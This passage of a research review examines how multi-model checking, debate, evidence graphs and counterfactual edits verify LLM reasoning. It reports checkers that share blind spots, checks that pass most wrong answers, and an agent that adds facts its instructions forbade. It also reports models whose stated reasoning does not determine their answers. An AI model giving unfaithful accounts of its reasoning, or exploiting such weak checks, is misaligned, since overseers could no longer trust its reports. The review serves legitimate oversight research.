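| Rule for blocking a graph | Errors missed, independent checkers | Errors missed, shared blind spot | Correct graphs blocked |
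|---|---|---|---|
| A single checker objects | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Any of three objects | 2.7% | 20.2% | 27.1% |
| At least two of three object | 21.6% | 23.4% | 2.8% |
| All three object | 65.7% | 46.4% | 0.1% |

If the checkers share a blind spot, letting any single checker block a graph reduces missed errors only from 30% to 20% and almost triples the number of correct graphs blocked. Ten checkers would still miss 20% of errors and would block 65% of correct graphs. The 10% false-alarm rate is realistic because it is close to that of the LLM reviewer that checked argument graphs for structural defects. A majority rule blocks fewer correct graphs but catches few additional errors.

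Checkers also miss errors when they lack the information needed to find them. If no checker sees the original problem, any number of them will pass the pens graph that uses 4 boxes throughout.

### How often models share errors

Language models appear to share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly stated connection, agreed 99.87% of the time.

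The study also found that more accurate models share more of their errors. A stronger checker may therefore catch more errors but be less independent of the other checkers. Some of these shared errors could come from faulty answer keys, which would mark two good models wrong for giving the same correct answer.

The pattern also appears in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, which the paper interprets as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. That figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because with four options per question, 15 random guesses would include the correct answer 98.7% of the time.

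Both studies measure errors in answering questions, which is a different task from checking someone else's steps. Two models that share a misconception will probably both approve a step based on it. But a model that makes an arithmetic slip might easily spot the same slip in another solution. Measuring directly how much verifiers' blind spots overlap would require giving several of them the same flawed graphs and counting the errors they all miss.

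### Debate compared with voting

Voting and debate both start with several independent answers to one question. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) used this to separate the effect of discussion from the effect of having several answers. Five copies of a model answered each question, and a majority vote on those first answers served as the baseline. The same copies then debated for two, three or five rounds before voting again. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over seven benchmarks. Its response counts are calculated from the definition of a round, in which all five agents answer again.

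| Method | Responses per question | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote, no debate | 5 | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, agents see all answers, 2 rounds | 15 | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, agents see all answers, 5 rounds | 30 | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Debate, agents see some answers, 2 rounds | 15 | 73.3 | 69.9 |

Voting did better than debate on average while using at most a third as many responses, and longer debates did worse than short ones. When a central agent combined the answers, two rounds of debate scored lower than a single agent with both models.

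For Qwen, the whole gap between voting and debate comes from simple arithmetic. On that benchmark, voting scored 99%, while two rounds of debate in which agents saw all the answers scored 76% and five rounds scored 67%. Averaged over the other six benchmarks, voting and the two-round debate both scored about 73%. For Llama, voting still led by more than two points with arithmetic excluded. The results show that debate added little beyond voting and occasionally reduced accuracy sharply.

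Choi and colleagues explain this with a model of how agents update their beliefs. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After reading the other answers, it adds one to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. If α₁ is the weight of the correct answer, A the total weight, c₁ the number of correct answers the agent reads and n the number it reads in all, its new belief in the correct answer is:

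p = (α₁ + c₁) / (A + n)

Suppose every agent starts with a weight of 6 on the correct answer and 4 on a wrong one, so its belief in the correct answer is 0.6. If it reads five answers, it can expect three to be correct and two to be wrong. Its expected new belief is (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), which is still 0.6. The belief is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. In this model, a single debate can raise or lower an agent's belief in the correct answer, but on average debates don't move agents towards the truth.

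Voting improves accuracy if the agents are more likely to give the correct answer than any other. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 68% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. Voting can therefore make a wrong answer more likely when the agents share a misconception.

The explanation assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons given for them. If an agent can recognise a valid argument, this assumption fails and debate could help. Choi and colleagues accept this possibility and report better results after changing the debate to give correct answers more influence than wrong ones.

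In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) looked more closely at what happens during a discussion. They used logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. Each agent first assigns a role to every player. The agents then discuss one player at a time and may revise their assignments, so researchers can see when a correct judgment changes to a wrong one. A vote on each player decides the final answer, and GPT-5 breaks ties.

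Wu and colleagues' baseline was a team of three small models from different developers that made one pass through the players. They changed one feature at a time and tested each setting on 100 puzzles. Compute varied between settings, because a fourth agent or a second pass adds responses. The strength of the individual models and the diversity of the team mattered most, while the order of discussion and visible confidence scores made little difference. Pressure from the majority made agents less likely to correct an error on their own. The test of team size can't separate size from strength, because the fourth agent was also the strongest.

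### Recovering a correct minority answer

A vote fails when only a minority of agents has the correct answer, and this is where debate has the most to offer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide the net gain of debate over an initial vote into three parts:

gain = H × R + N × I − V × L

H is the share of questions where the vote is wrong but at least one agent is right, and R is the share of these that the debate corrects. N is the share of questions where no agent starts with the right answer, and I is the share of these where the debate ends with the right answer. V is the share of questions where the vote is right, and L is the share of these where the debate ends with a wrong answer.

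In one test on 300 questions, the initial vote among four agents was correct on 217. On another 35, the vote was wrong but at least one agent had the right answer, and debate corrected the vote on 16 of them. Debate also led to correct answers on two questions that no agent had initially answered correctly, but it changed six votes from right to wrong, for a net gain of 12 correct answers.

Zhao and colleagues compared a vote over 20 independent answers with four agents after three rounds of debate. The debaters have written 16 responses by then, but their prompts are longer because they include the other agents' answers. Across eight sets of questions, ordinary debate averaged 74.8% and the vote 71.6% with Qwen3-4B. With OLMo-3-7B, debate averaged 60.1% and the vote 58.2%.

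Most of the Qwen gap comes from 60 questions on morality, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. On the other seven sets, the average difference was 0.8 points. With OLMo, the vote scored higher on four of the eight sets, including both mathematics sets. Zhao and colleagues later repeated the debates with five random seeds but did not repeat the 20-answer vote, so the comparison relies on a single run. In those repeats, ordinary debate with Qwen averaged 67.7% on the morality questions, well above the 50% in the main comparison.

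Other experiments give better evidence that agents in a discussion can respond to more than the number of votes for each answer. Zhao and colleagues took correct and incorrect explanations of equal length, removed the final answers, and showed them to an agent. The correct explanations moved the agent further towards the right answer than the incorrect ones did, in all four combinations of model and benchmark.

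They also built more varied teams by making small random changes to a model's weights and choosing four versions that solved different problems. Averaged over the five seeds, these teams beat ordinary debate by 1.0 to 2.0 points. The method first requires testing hundreds of altered models, which the matched budget doesn't include. For Qwen, this testing took about 27 to 110 GPU-hours per dataset, out of roughly 900 for all the reported experiments.

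Agreement grew much faster than accuracy as the debates went on. The table averages four kinds of team over five benchmarks, in percent.

| Debate rounds completed | Majority vote correct | At least one agent correct | All agents agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.1 | 84.0 | 66.5 |
| 1 | 78.1 | 85.3 | 72.1 |
| 2 | 78.3 | 82.2 | 86.1 |
| 3 | 78.4 | 80.6 | 91.7 |
| 5 | 78.2 | 79.3 | 95.8 |

Almost all the improvement came in the first round of debate. After that, agents with the right answer increasingly abandoned it. The debate scored about two points higher than a vote among the four initial answers, which takes far less computation.

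### Debating only the uncertain cases

If debate helps on some questions and harms others, a system could use it only when the first answer is doubtful. Baba and Chudziak (2026) tested this in *From Argument Components to Graphs* on the arrows of an argument graph. For each pair of statements in a student essay, the system decides whether one supports the other, attacks it or is unrelated to it.

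A Manager, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first estimates the probability of each label. The system randomly assigns the two most likely labels to a Proponent and an Opponent, which also use Gemini 2.5 Flash and debate for two rounds. A Judge, the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, then decides. It is instructed to penalise unsupported leaps and to choose "no relation" if neither side makes a case. With gating, the system accepts the Manager's label without a debate if the Manager's confidence is above a threshold.

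The table gives results for 2,407 pairs. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the three labels, so the rare "attack" label counts as much as the others.

| Method | Pairs debated | Labels improved | Labels made worse | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | 0 | – | – | 0.562 |
| Debate on every pair | 2,407 | 249 | 236 | 0.561 |
| Debate below 70% confidence | 332 | 84 | 48 | 0.585 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 0 | – | – | 0.578 |

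Debating every pair worsened almost as many labels as it improved. When the Manager was confident, one debater had to defend an unlikely label and sometimes persuaded the Judge. Debating a pair takes six model calls instead of one, so gating reduced the total from 14,442 to 4,067.

The advantage over Gemini 2.5 Pro alone is only 0.007, and Baba and Chudziak did not test it for statistical significance. Only 42 pairs in the test set had the "attack" label, so a few decisions could account for the difference. They also chose the 70% threshold using results on the same test pairs. At 75%, the score drops to 0.571, below the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

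The debate may not have caused the improvement. Gating sends the hard cases to a stronger model, which might have done just as well without reading an argument. Giving the same 332 pairs directly to Gemini 2.5 Pro would settle this, but the paper doesn't include that test.

### What separate roles add

These results weaken the case for elaborate teams, but voting can't replace every kind of checking. Voting works only if the system can detect when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and multiple-choice options but hard for explanations or lists of objections.

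Roles can also direct a model's attention. In the experiments on step-by-step checking, the same model found many more errors when it examined one part of a solution at a time. A Skeptic whose only task is to question claims might find more errors for a similar reason. Separate contexts also keep a checker from reading the solver's justification before forming its own view, and some designs use them to support faithfulness.

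The evidence for roles is weaker than the evidence for voting, because neither MAVEN nor the debates over argument graphs showed a clear gain in accuracy from the roles themselves. A role seems most likely to be worth adding when it gives the checker something the solver lacked, such as the source document, a calculator or a model with different training, rather than just giving another copy of the same model a title like "Researcher".

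### What agreement proves about a step

Agents can agree on an answer but reach it by different steps. One agent may reach 30 pens by a sound calculation and another through two errors that cancel out, and both count as votes for that answer. A system can learn about a step from agreement only if it asks each agent about that step.

Even then, the value of agreement depends on how independent the checkers are. Suppose one step in ten is wrong and the checkers have the illustrative error rates used earlier. A step that one checker accepts is wrong 3.6% of the time. If three independent checkers accept it, that falls to 0.4%. If the three share the 20% blind spot, it falls only to 3.0%, so the second and third checkers add very little.

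Agreement after a discussion is even weaker evidence, because the agents have read each other's answers. In Zhao and colleagues' debates, all the agents agreed on 95.8% of questions after five rounds, but the majority was right on only 78.2%. Even if the majority was wrong every time the agents disagreed, they agreed on a wrong answer for at least 17.6% of questions, or nearly one in five of their unanimous answers. A system that reports agreement as confidence should therefore use the agents' first answers, before any discussion.

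An objection can outweigh many approvals if it includes a reason that a program can test, because the test result overrides the vote. When no such test exists, a designer can at least measure what each extra checker adds by inserting known errors into correct graphs and counting the ones only that checker catches.

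## Graphs that link an agent's claims to its evidence

The Researcher in MAVEN could check a claim only against what the model had learned in training. An agent with tools can open files, query databases and run code, and the software that carries out these actions can log them. Some nodes in the agent's reasoning graph can then stand for logged events, such as a query and the number it returned, while others are still sentences the model wrote.

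### Recorded events and stated reasons

Suppose the number of boxes Ana bought is in a spreadsheet, and an agent writes, "The spreadsheet lists 3 boxes. I used it because it is more recent than the invoice." The log can show that the agent opened the spreadsheet and that the cell contained a 3. These are recorded events, because software other than the model logged them. The agent's second sentence is a stated reason. A program can compare the dates of the two files, but the log can't show that the agent chose the spreadsheet because of them. Testing that requires other methods, such as examining the model's internal computation.

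Recorded events make grounding easier to check. If the node for the number of boxes is tied to a spreadsheet cell, a program can read the cell again, but someone still has to decide whether it was the right cell.

### How VeriGraph builds an evidence graph

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, describe an agent that builds such a graph while it analyses data. The agent writes Python code, reads the output and writes more code. Its graph has data nodes, which hold files, tables and computed values, and claim nodes, which hold sentences. Three kinds of edge connect them:

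- Computational edges run from data to data. If the code calculates an average from a table, an edge runs from the table to the average.
- Grounding edges run from data to a claim. The agent calls a function named "bind" with a sentence that contains blanks and the variables that fill them, and the software inserts the values.
- Derivational edges run from claims to a further claim. The agent calls a function named "infer" with a list of premises, a conclusion and a reason why it follows.

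At the end, the agent submits one or more claims as its answer, and the software keeps only the parts of the graph that lead to those claims.

The software can work out the computational edges by comparing the variables before and after each piece of code runs and finding which ones the code read. In practice, it stores the input files and all the code in order instead of these edges, so a reviewer who doubts a number can rerun the code up to that point.

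The bind function rejects a sentence with no blanks, so every grounded claim contains at least one value from the program's memory. But the agent chooses the words around that value. In one published example, a report on card payments, the agent claims that fee rates run from 10% to 99%, with a mean of 54.3%. Merchants don't pay half of each sale in card fees, so the agent has probably put a percent sign on numbers in another unit. The numbers come from the file, but the software doesn't check their unit.

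Another claim in that report is that 8 a.m. has the highest rate of fraudulent disputes between 8 and 10 a.m., at 6.43%. Jin and colleagues call this an hourly fraud peak. But the rate for the whole dataset is 7.79%, so other hours must have higher rates.

### One claim from data file to report

The payments report also contains a claim whose whole path to its evidence is published. The agent had a file of 138,236 payments, six supporting files and an open-ended request for a report. Each payment has a one-letter code called an ACI. The agent found that 42.28% of payments with code G led to fraudulent disputes, and used this to argue that fraud is concentrated in a few places.

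| Link | What a reviewer can examine | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Payments file → table in memory | The logged code that loads the file | Recorded |
| Table → 42.28% | The logged code that groups payments by ACI and averages them | Can be recomputed |
| 42.28% → "ACI code 'G' has a dispute rate of 42.28%" | The stored value and the agent's wording | Value recorded, wording judged |
| This claim and two others → fraud risk is concentrated | The agent's premises and stated reason | Judged |
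| Claims → finished report | Prose that a language model wrote from the claims | Judged |

"Judged" means a person or a language model has to read both texts and decide whether one supports the other. VeriGraph uses a model for this during training, but not when the agent works on a new task, so a reviewer has to make that decision.

The fourth link has two faults. Its other two premises are that credit card payments had a dispute rate of 10.65% and that one merchant's payments through one card scheme had a rate of 10%. The agent adds that all three figures "independently" exceed the average of 7.79%. None of the three premises, as published, contains that average, and the agent's instructions forbid new facts at this step.

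The figures are not independent either. Of the 25,463 payments with code G, 42.28% were disputed, or about 10,766. Of all 138,236 payments in the dataset, 7.79% were disputed, or about 10,769, so nearly every dispute involved code G. The credit card figure counts the same disputes in a different way. The graph makes these faults easier to find because it puts the premises beside the conclusion.

The last link depends on an instruction to the report-writing model not to invent facts. Even the first link can be weaker than it is here. In another published example, about which of three warehouses to restock, the agent typed the numbers from the table into its code instead of loading a file. The log contains only what the agent typed, so someone has to compare those numbers with the source.

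### The training reward

Jin and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and trained it on example runs by a larger model. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that has three main parts:

R = 0.40 × P + 0.15 × D + 0.35 × A

P is the share of the agent's code actions that ran without an error. D is the average verdict on its infer steps, where a judge model, GPT-4o mini, gives +1 if the conclusion follows from the premises and −1 if it doesn't. (The penalty is −0.5 in the paper's main text.) A is the same judge's 0–3 score for the submitted answer, divided by 3. Other terms penalise missing answers and overlong responses, and the total can't exceed 0.8. Grounding has no reward of its own because the bind function rejects claims with no link to data.

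These weights give the agent little reason to draw inferences. If all its code runs and its answer gets full marks, it earns 0.75 without any infer steps. Adding only sound inferences raises this to 0.80, where the cap applies, and adding only unsound ones lowers it to 0.60.

The combined reward still worked better than rewarding the answer alone. It raised the average score over four benchmarks from 70.4 to 73.7, while rewarding only the answer lowered it to 65.4. Jin and colleagues suggest that the answer-only reward encouraged long, redundant runs. They did not test the reward without its inference part, so the gain may have come mainly from rewarding code that runs.

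### What the 87.61% grounding rate counts

The four benchmarks cover questions about single tables, analysis of one or several data files, and research reports. DSBench is the one with several related files per task. Language models judged the answers. In the table, "ordinary agent" means a model that can run Python code but doesn't build an evidence graph.

| System | Average score | DSBench | Grounding rate |
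|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary agent | 62.35 | 38.04 | 59.52 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary agent | 72.01 | 53.07 | 78.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary agent | 73.22 | 53.07 | 73.57 |
| VeriGraph-8B | 73.68 | 66.43 | 87.61 |
| VeriGraph-8B, trained without complete example runs | 37.78 | 69.63 | 95.01 |

VeriGraph-8B has a slightly higher average than Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, because of its lead on DSBench. Claude Opus 4.5 did better on the other three benchmarks. VeriGraph also had up to 50 turns, while the ordinary agents had up to 30.

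The grounding rate is the number of supported factual claims divided by the number of all such claims in the final answers. A language model first splits each answer into single claims. For each claim, the system selects the most similar pieces of evidence by looking for shared numbers, shared words and exact matches. A language model then decides whether this evidence is enough to support the claim.

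The judge sees only the agent's own record, which for VeriGraph is the claim nodes in the final graph, without the data or the code. The judge, a language model that the paper does not name, found support for 87.61% of the answers' claims in other sentences the agent had written. Nobody reran the calculations for this test. The claim about 54.3% card fees would probably count as grounded, because the graph contains the same statement. By the paper's definitions, the final graph also seems to include the submitted claims themselves. If so, the judge could accept an answer using the answer's own wording as support.

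The ordinary agents' evidence is the full log of their thoughts, code and output. A sentence in an answer is harder to match with a printed table than with another sentence, so some of VeriGraph's advantage may come from the format. The paper reports that VeriGraph's grounding rate is 14.04 points higher than that of the strongest ordinary agent, Claude Opus 4.5, which had the highest average score. The lead over GPT-5.4, the ordinary agent with the highest grounding rate, is 9.09 points.

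The grounding rate can be high even when most answers are wrong, as the last row of the table shows. When the agent was trained without complete example runs, it got only about 6% of the single-table questions right, but its grounding rate rose to 95.01%. The rate counts only the claims an agent makes, so leaving out most of what a question asks for doesn't lower it. Jin and colleagues therefore report it alongside task scores.

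They also had two judge models score 50 examples for grounding, and the scores were mostly close. Since language models share many errors, this is weaker evidence than agreement with human reviewers would be.

### How LEDGER traces a claim back through a session

VeriGraph requires an agent that has learned to build the graph. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) instead builds one from the records of an unmodified agent. Kim, Miao and Liu tested it with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which sends a notice at fixed points, such as before and after a tool call, and keeps a transcript of the session.

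The graph has three layers. An ordinary program creates the lowest one by sorting the transcript into messages, tool calls, results and other records, each linked to its original line. A language model groups these records into evidence nodes, such as a command with its output or a file the agent changed. It then groups these nodes into phases of work, such as inspecting data or validating a result.

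The same model draws the edges, which have labels such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from the agent's final claim, follow the edges back to a plot or a test, and open the original records. The records are reliable as far as the capture is complete, but the edges are a model's interpretation. Even a "produces" edge is an inference, because the model works out which file a command created by reading the text of the command and its output.

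Kim and colleagues evaluated LEDGER with two case studies, both using GPT-5.5 in Codex. In the first, the agent cleaned hourly air-quality readings and reported the typical daily pattern. Its first script failed because it needed a software package that wasn't installed. The graph linked the final claim to the report, tables and plot, and back through the failed script, the repair and the successful second run.

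In the second, the agent extended NetworkX, a Python graph library, with a function that finds a shortest path visiting given points in order. After the first version passed its tests, the agent checked what should happen when a point doesn't exist, then added a safeguard and another test. The agent's final message mentions one passing run, but the graph shows the two stages separately, so a reviewer can see which test covered which behaviour.

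These examples show that the interface can bring useful details together. Kim and colleagues did not count wrong or missing edges, or test whether reviewers who have the graph find mistakes more easily than reviewers who have only the log. They call the graph an aid to auditing rather than a source of truth, and propose building it repeatedly from the same session to see whether it changes.

LEDGER also has no edge for evidence against a claim, whereas Argumentative LLMs include attacking arguments. A reviewer who follows LEDGER's "supports" edges sees only the evidence in favour. If an agent ignored a result that contradicted its conclusion, the reviewer would have to find that result elsewhere in the graph.

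### A planner that writes its own checks

VeriGraph and LEDGER help a reviewer examine claims that an agent has already made. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriMAP, in which a planner sets the requirements for each step in advance. The planner, GPT-4.1, splits a task into a DAG of subtasks. For each subtask, it writes an instruction, the names of the inputs and outputs, and one or more verification functions. These functions are either Python tests or written criteria that a language model applies.

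GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model, carries out each subtask without seeing the whole task. Each result must pass every check. If it still fails after the allowed retries, the planner receives a record of the failure and writes a new plan, for up to five rounds.

The first four rows of the table show accuracy in percent. MultiHopRAG contains questions about news articles, HumanEval and BigCodeBench-Hard test programming, and Olympiads contains competition mathematics.

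| | MultiHopRAG | HumanEval | BigCodeBench-Hard | GSM8K | Olympiads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone, with tools | 68.4 | 90.2 | 36.5 | 91.8 | 40.8 |
| Plan without checks | 67.0 | 78.9 | 28.4 | 57.2 | 21.4 |
| Plan with one general check per subtask | 77.6 | 89.0 | 28.4 | 87.0 | 29.0 |
| VeriMAP | 78.2 | 93.9 | 40.5 | 93.6 | 41.2 |
| Wrong results that passed VeriMAP's checks | 21.2 | 2.1 | 23.0 | 6.4 | 55.4 |

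On the two hardest sets, Olympiads and BigCodeBench-Hard, VeriMAP was about 12 points more accurate with checks written for each subtask than with general checks. Its gain over GPT-4.1 working alone was much smaller, at 0.4 points on Olympiads and three of the 74 tasks in BigCodeBench-Hard. With OpenAI's o3 as the planner, VeriMAP beat o3 alone by 9.8 points on Olympiads, but with Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, it did almost 20 points worse on MultiHopRAG than Claude Sonnet 4 alone.

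The bottom row appears to give shares of all tasks, because its figure for GSM8K equals the share of wrong answers. If so, every wrong answer on GSM8K passed its checks, as did about 94% of wrong answers on Olympiads and between a third and two fifths of wrong results on the two programming sets. Programming gives the planner more to test, since a check can run the code.

One likely cause is that the planner writes both the instruction and the check. If it misreads the pens problem as having 4 boxes, its instruction may be to multiply 12 by 4, and its test may expect 48. The test then passes, and the log records this correctly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a weak planner can write poor checks, but they did not measure how many wrong answers passed because the instruction and the check contained the same error. Other wrong answers may have passed because the checks were too loose, for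 example if they tested only the format.

VeriMAP's main example shows a check that avoided this problem. The task is to find a value of x that never solves an equation, whatever the value of a. The model answered 2 and −2, but −2 solves the equation for every a. A general-purpose verifier accepted both answers. VeriMAP's Python test substituted each answer into the original equation and rejected −2, and the model then corrected its answer. The test caught the mistake because it used the original problem and didn't rely on the steps that had produced the answer.

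### How AI scientists use evidence

An agent can record a result accurately and then ignore it. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for this in agents that carry out scientific tasks. Their study includes more than 25,000 runs in eight domains, from simulating materials to identifying unknown ions in a solution. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all released in 2024 or 2025.

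For a sample of the runs, Ríos-García and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to extract a graph from the agent's messages. The model first labelled steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments, then added edges for relations such as testing, using or contradicting. Every node and edge had to include a supporting quotation, and a program checked that the quotation appeared in the cited message. The researchers then searched the graphs for patterns of good and bad reasoning.

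| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent gathers evidence and proceeds without using it | 68% |
| The agent states a hypothesis without designing a test for it | 53% |
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| The agent revises a belief after evidence refutes it | 26% |
| Several independent tests bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The 68% is the share of traces in which the agent left some evidence unused, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. The graph captures an agent's use of evidence only when it appears in the text. For example, after a message that a file has been converted, an agent may sensibly go on to the next step without comment. This could help explain why the rate was highest, at 82%, in tasks with a set procedure, where the agents performed best.

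The results are more worrying for tasks that require forming and testing hypotheses, where agents left evidence unused in 60% of traces and stated untested hypotheses in 63%. An agent trying to identify an ion needs to compare each test result with the remaining possibilities, so a missing comparison is more likely to be a real gap in the reasoning.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better reasoning will require changing how models are trained. Switching the software around the model from one standard design to another had little effect on success. Unlike VeriGraph, neither design required agents to link claims to evidence. Jin and colleagues found that instructing a model to build an evidence graph improved its grounding rate, but training it to do so worked better.

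To test the annotation, Ríos-García and colleagues compared human and model labels on 25 traces. Human annotators agreed with each other 92.6% of the time and with the model 95.7% of the time. The human annotators' agreement score was 0.853, on a scale where 0 is the level expected from coin tosses and 1 is perfect agreement. For a yes-or-no label, this score is just the 92.6% rescaled, since 2 × 0.926 − 1 = 0.852.

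The sample is small, and an expert had revised the model's instructions until its labels matched the expert's own reading, which may have raised the agreement. High agreement is also easier to reach when a pattern is rare. An annotator who always answered "no" would be right 93% of the time about a pattern that occurs in 7% of traces. If the model mislabels about 4% of traces for each pattern, the errors would change the 68% figure little but could account for much of the 7%.

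## Whether the answer changes when the graph is edited

The agents that Ríos-García and colleagues studied often recorded evidence but did not use it. Similarly, a model can write a reasoning graph in which every node is correct, yet get its answer by some other route. Researchers test for this with an intervention, in which they edit the graph and ask the model to answer again.

In the pens problem, node C contains 12 × 3 = 36. Suppose a researcher changes the result to 40, leaves the problem unchanged and has the model finish from there. If the answer depends on node C, the model should write 40 − 6 = 34. If it still answers 30, it probably recalculated from the original problem or remembered the answer. Nwadike and colleagues state generally that if a model depends on its steps, changing a step that matters should predictably change the output.

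An answer of 31 would also be a change, but it would show only that the edit had disturbed the model. The researcher therefore has to know which answer the edited graph implies. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) describes a protocol that changes one value in a graph and has a program redo the later calculations to find the new answer. The protocol also includes a placebo edit that keeps the meaning and should not change the answer.

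The result also depends on which node the researcher edits. If the researcher changes node B to 4 boxes but leaves 36 in node C, the graph contradicts itself, and a model that answers 30 may have followed node C. To avoid this, the researcher can edit the last step before the answer or update the later nodes to match.

### Four tasks in which a rule fixes the answer

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran this test on 12 open models. In each of their four tasks, the model fills in a structure and then gives an answer. A fixed rule determines the correct answer from the structure, so each edited structure has exactly one correct answer.

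| Task and dataset | What the model writes first | Edit | Final answer | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers (RiceChem) | True or False for 6–8 rubric items | Flip an item | A score | 1,233 |
| Fact-checking (AVeriTeC) | True or False for 1–7 sub-questions | Flip answers | Supported or refuted | 178 |
| Checking a statement against a table (TabFact) | A query that tests the statement | Change a column or operator | True or false | 1,252 |
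| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | The value of each variable, line by line | Change a value | The output | 788 |

These structures are simpler than most reasoning graphs. A checklist amounts to a graph with an arrow from every item to the answer, and a code trace is close to a chain.

If the model's structure was right, the researchers introduce an error that changes the implied answer (a counterfactual edit). If it was wrong, they replace it with the reference structure (a correction). They then place the edited structure at the start of the model's own reply, followed by a phrase such as "Final grade", and the model adds only the answer. The model can't reason further or object, but it can still answer from the original question, which stays in the prompt.

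### One grade worked by hand

In a published example from the grading task, students have to explain why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom, and why the fifth takes so much more energy than the fourth. The rubric has eight items, and the score is the number marked True. For one student, Qwen3-8B marked seven items True and gave a score of 7. Somov and colleagues then changed one item from True to False. That item was whether the student correctly explained how potential energy relates to ionization energy. Six items were still True, and the model gave a score of 6, as the rule requires.

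For another student, the model marked four checklist items True but gave a score of 6. The paper describes this checklist as supporting a 6, despite the four True items. The reference checklist had two True items, and when it replaced the model's checklist, the model gave a score of 2.

Two measures summarise such cases. Let m be the structure the model wrote, y its answer, and C(m) the answer that the rule computes from m. After the edit, these become m\*, y\* and C(m\*). Then:

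- F_ID is the share of examples in which y = C(m), so the answer matches the model's own structure.
- F_Strong is the share in which y = C(m) and also y\* = C(m\*), so the answer matches both before and after the edit.

The first student's case counts towards both measures. The second counts towards neither, even though the model followed the correction, because its original score didn't match its own checklist.

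A high F_ID alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model could choose a score from an overall impression of the student's work and then fill in a checklist that fits. The difference between the two measures is the share of examples in which the answer matched at first but no longer did after the edit.

### Results for the 12 models

Each row of the table averages the results of all 12 models. The last column is F_Strong divided by F_ID, the share of initially matching answers that also matched after the edit.

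| Task | F_ID | Answer matches after the edit | F_Strong | Initial matches that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 72% |
| Fact-checking | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 65% |
| Table queries | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 75% |
| Code traces | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 49% |

Somov and colleagues report an average gap between F_ID and F_Strong of about 18 to 23 percentage points on every task except table queries. For fact-checking, the means are 0.72 and 0.49. These averages match their per-model results only if the largest model, Qwen3-235B, is left out. With it included, the gaps are 18 to 24 points.

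It may be reasonable to leave that model out of the fact-checking average. Its accuracy on fact-checking was 40%, then fell to 4% and then 0% as the researchers made the instructions more forceful. Guessing between the two possible verdicts would do far better, so the scoring program probably couldn't read the format of many of the model's replies.

The gap for table queries is only 7 points because the models' answers rarely matched their own queries before the edit, so the match rate had little room to fall. Among the answers that did match, about the same share still matched after the edit as in grading, so the models were not much more faithful on table queries.

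Larger models didn't always follow their structures more closely:

| Model | Grading, F_ID | Grading, F_Strong | Code traces, F_ID | Code traces, F_Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

On code traces, Qwen3-235B had the highest F_ID, but its F_Strong was only 0.16. When its original answer matched its trace, it followed the edited trace about 22% of the time. It was the best of the 12 models at predicting what programs return, so it could probably work out what the edited trace implied. Somov and colleagues suggest that stronger models compute the output directly from the code, which is still in the prompt. Grading offers less of a shortcut because the rubric defines the score. On code,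 Llama 3.1-70B kept more of its matches after the edit than the large Qwen models did, so size isn't the only factor.

In fact-checking, the models can also reach a verdict without a checklist, and when they did, they were right 82% of the time on average. Asking for a checklist first lowered this to 59%.

### Handing the last step to a tool

A model might not use an edited checklist, or it might use the checklist but add up the items wrongly. To tell these cases apart, Somov and colleagues had eight models pass the structure to a tool that applied the rule exactly. They counted the tool's result as the model's answer.

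In most settings, the gap between F_ID and F_Strong fell below 3 points. For Qwen3-8B on fact-checking, it fell from 63 points to at most 3, although the same model's starting gap is 41 in the main results. Some small models still had large gaps in grading, with 26 points for Gemma-2 2B and 18 for Falcon-3 3B.

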